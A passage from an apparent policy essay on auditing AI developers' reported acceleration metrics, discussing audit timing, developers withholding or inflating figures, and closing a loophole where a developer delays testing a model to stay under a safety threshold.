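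A developer could shorten the delay by having the practitioner examine its counting system before the quarter ends, leaving only the final totals to test. This is feasible for code and spending. For a capability index, the practitioner could approve the baseline and the rules for adding models in advance, then check each new model's scores as they arrive. The attribution to AI would still take months of interviews.

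An old attested figure can also be useful, because it records a point on the trend that the developer can't later revise without explanation, and an investor or regulator can compare it with newer, unchecked numbers. It is of little use for urgent decisions.

### Silence and distortion

A developer that finds attestation inconvenient can stop publishing the figure, just as many developers stopped disclosing their training compute in 2024. A rule that applied only to published numbers would give developers a reason to publish nothing, or to replace "1.9 times" with a phrase like "significant acceleration". To prevent this, a regulator would have to require developers to publish the figure, or at least to explain publicly if they stop reporting it.

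Attestation could also make the metrics less reliable. Staff would feel more pressure to raise a number watched by investors, regulators and an accounting firm than Amazon's staff felt from an internal leaderboard of AI use. The share of code written by AI is the easiest metric to inflate. Computing's share of research spending would be harder to fake, since raising it means spending more on computing or cutting staff.

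Near a safety threshold, developers would instead have an incentive to report a lower score. A developer at 1.9 could stay under 2 by delaying its tests of a strong internal model until the next reporting period. The criteria could close this loophole by requiring a score for every model within a fixed number of days after staff start using it. To stay under 2, the developer would then have to miss a deadline that a practitioner could check, or slow down its research, which is the purpose of the threshold.
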